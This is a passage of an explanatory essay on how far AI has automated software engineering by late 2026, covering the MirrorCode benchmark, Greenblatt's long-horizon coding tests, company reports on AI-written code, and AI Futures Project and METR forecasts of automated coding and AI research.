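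In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, models try to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The hardest programs would take an unaided engineer weeks to months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, while the budget in many coding benchmarks is only $1 to $10 per task. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so 56% is probably out of date.

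A MirrorCode task is hundreds of times larger than a five-line Django fix, but it involves little product design because the original program already determines what the new one should do. One commenter on the announcement objected that many of these programs are collections of fairly standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. This does seem to limit what the result shows about architecture, but it doesn't make weeks of unsupervised work trivial.

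Greenblatt's explanation is that models do best when they can easily check their own work. A model can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. It will make mistakes and bad choices, but most do little lasting damage because the next round of tests exposes them. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks whose results a computer can check.

He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low, and he sometimes had to remind the models of their priorities or tell them to keep going. On a difficult AI research task, where progress depended more on finding good ideas, they made a few days to just over a week of progress.

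In March 2026, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that models had a time horizon of between one month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times longer than the horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had once expected a factor of four. So on this kind of software work, models may already have reached the one-month horizon expected in 2029 from METR's trend. Greenblatt thinks the tasks that models complete 90% of the time are much shorter.

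These examples come largely from his own tests, and he doesn't identify the projects, so nobody else can check how hard they were. But they agree with MirrorCode, and together they suggest that a task's size is less of a barrier to automation than Brand and Denain implied. Design and creative problem solving, as they called it, does still seem to be a barrier, since Greenblatt finds that models have poor judgement on loosely specified work and that this is improving more slowly than their other skills. New features can be easy or hard to automate, depending on how precisely someone can say what the feature should do. The low scores on Real-SWE, which has vague instructions and undocumented business rules, are consistent with this.

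### What AI companies report

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Both companies have therefore automated most of their coding if that means writing the code, but if it means finishing whole tasks alone, AI did so for at most 12% of DeepMind's changes. Neither figure measures how many engineers a company could do without.

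In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure the share of its research and development that AI carries out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

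By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while humans supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous. The exact level is hard to trust because Anthropic's own model gave the ratings, but such a large rise would be difficult to explain by rating errors alone, unless the errors changed over those six months.

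Brand and Denain were right that engineers would still have work to do, but that work differs somewhat from what they described. Infobae reports that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review what the AI writes. SWE-bench Verified does not measure how much of this supervision a model needs.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project no longer relies mainly on coding benchmarks to forecast when AI could replace engineers. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

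Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting value:

| Current uplift | Source of the estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
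|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | autumn 2027 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | METR's follow-up, returning developers | spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | METR's follow-up, new recruits | spring 2030 |

METR's figures are for older tools and are probably too low, so the last two dates are better read as the latest this model would give than as forecasts. The staff survey's figure is probably too high, because developers in METR's first trial badly overestimated their own speed. After weighing other evidence, the three forecasters had medians in August that ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

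In November they moved sharply towards earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

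The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main findings. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

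That 1.7 is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be between 1.2x and 2.6x. When METR included models from all developers, it found an overall rate of only 1.4x, which would make AI's contribution about 1.3x. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check how METR reached its conclusions.

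Lifland and colleagues use several other methods, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods are not independent, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. One extrapolates Anthropic's automation ratings, another uses self-reported uplift, and the main model keeps only the scenarios that match METR's estimate.

The forecast still depends partly on benchmarks. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Some acceleration seems likely, since every alternative analysis METR tried gave a higher rate than the old one. Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 depends more on how quickly models improve at choosing what to work on and judging the results. In the spring, Greenblatt considered this the models'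 main weakness, and his median date for AI contributing more than humans to AI research was early 2031.
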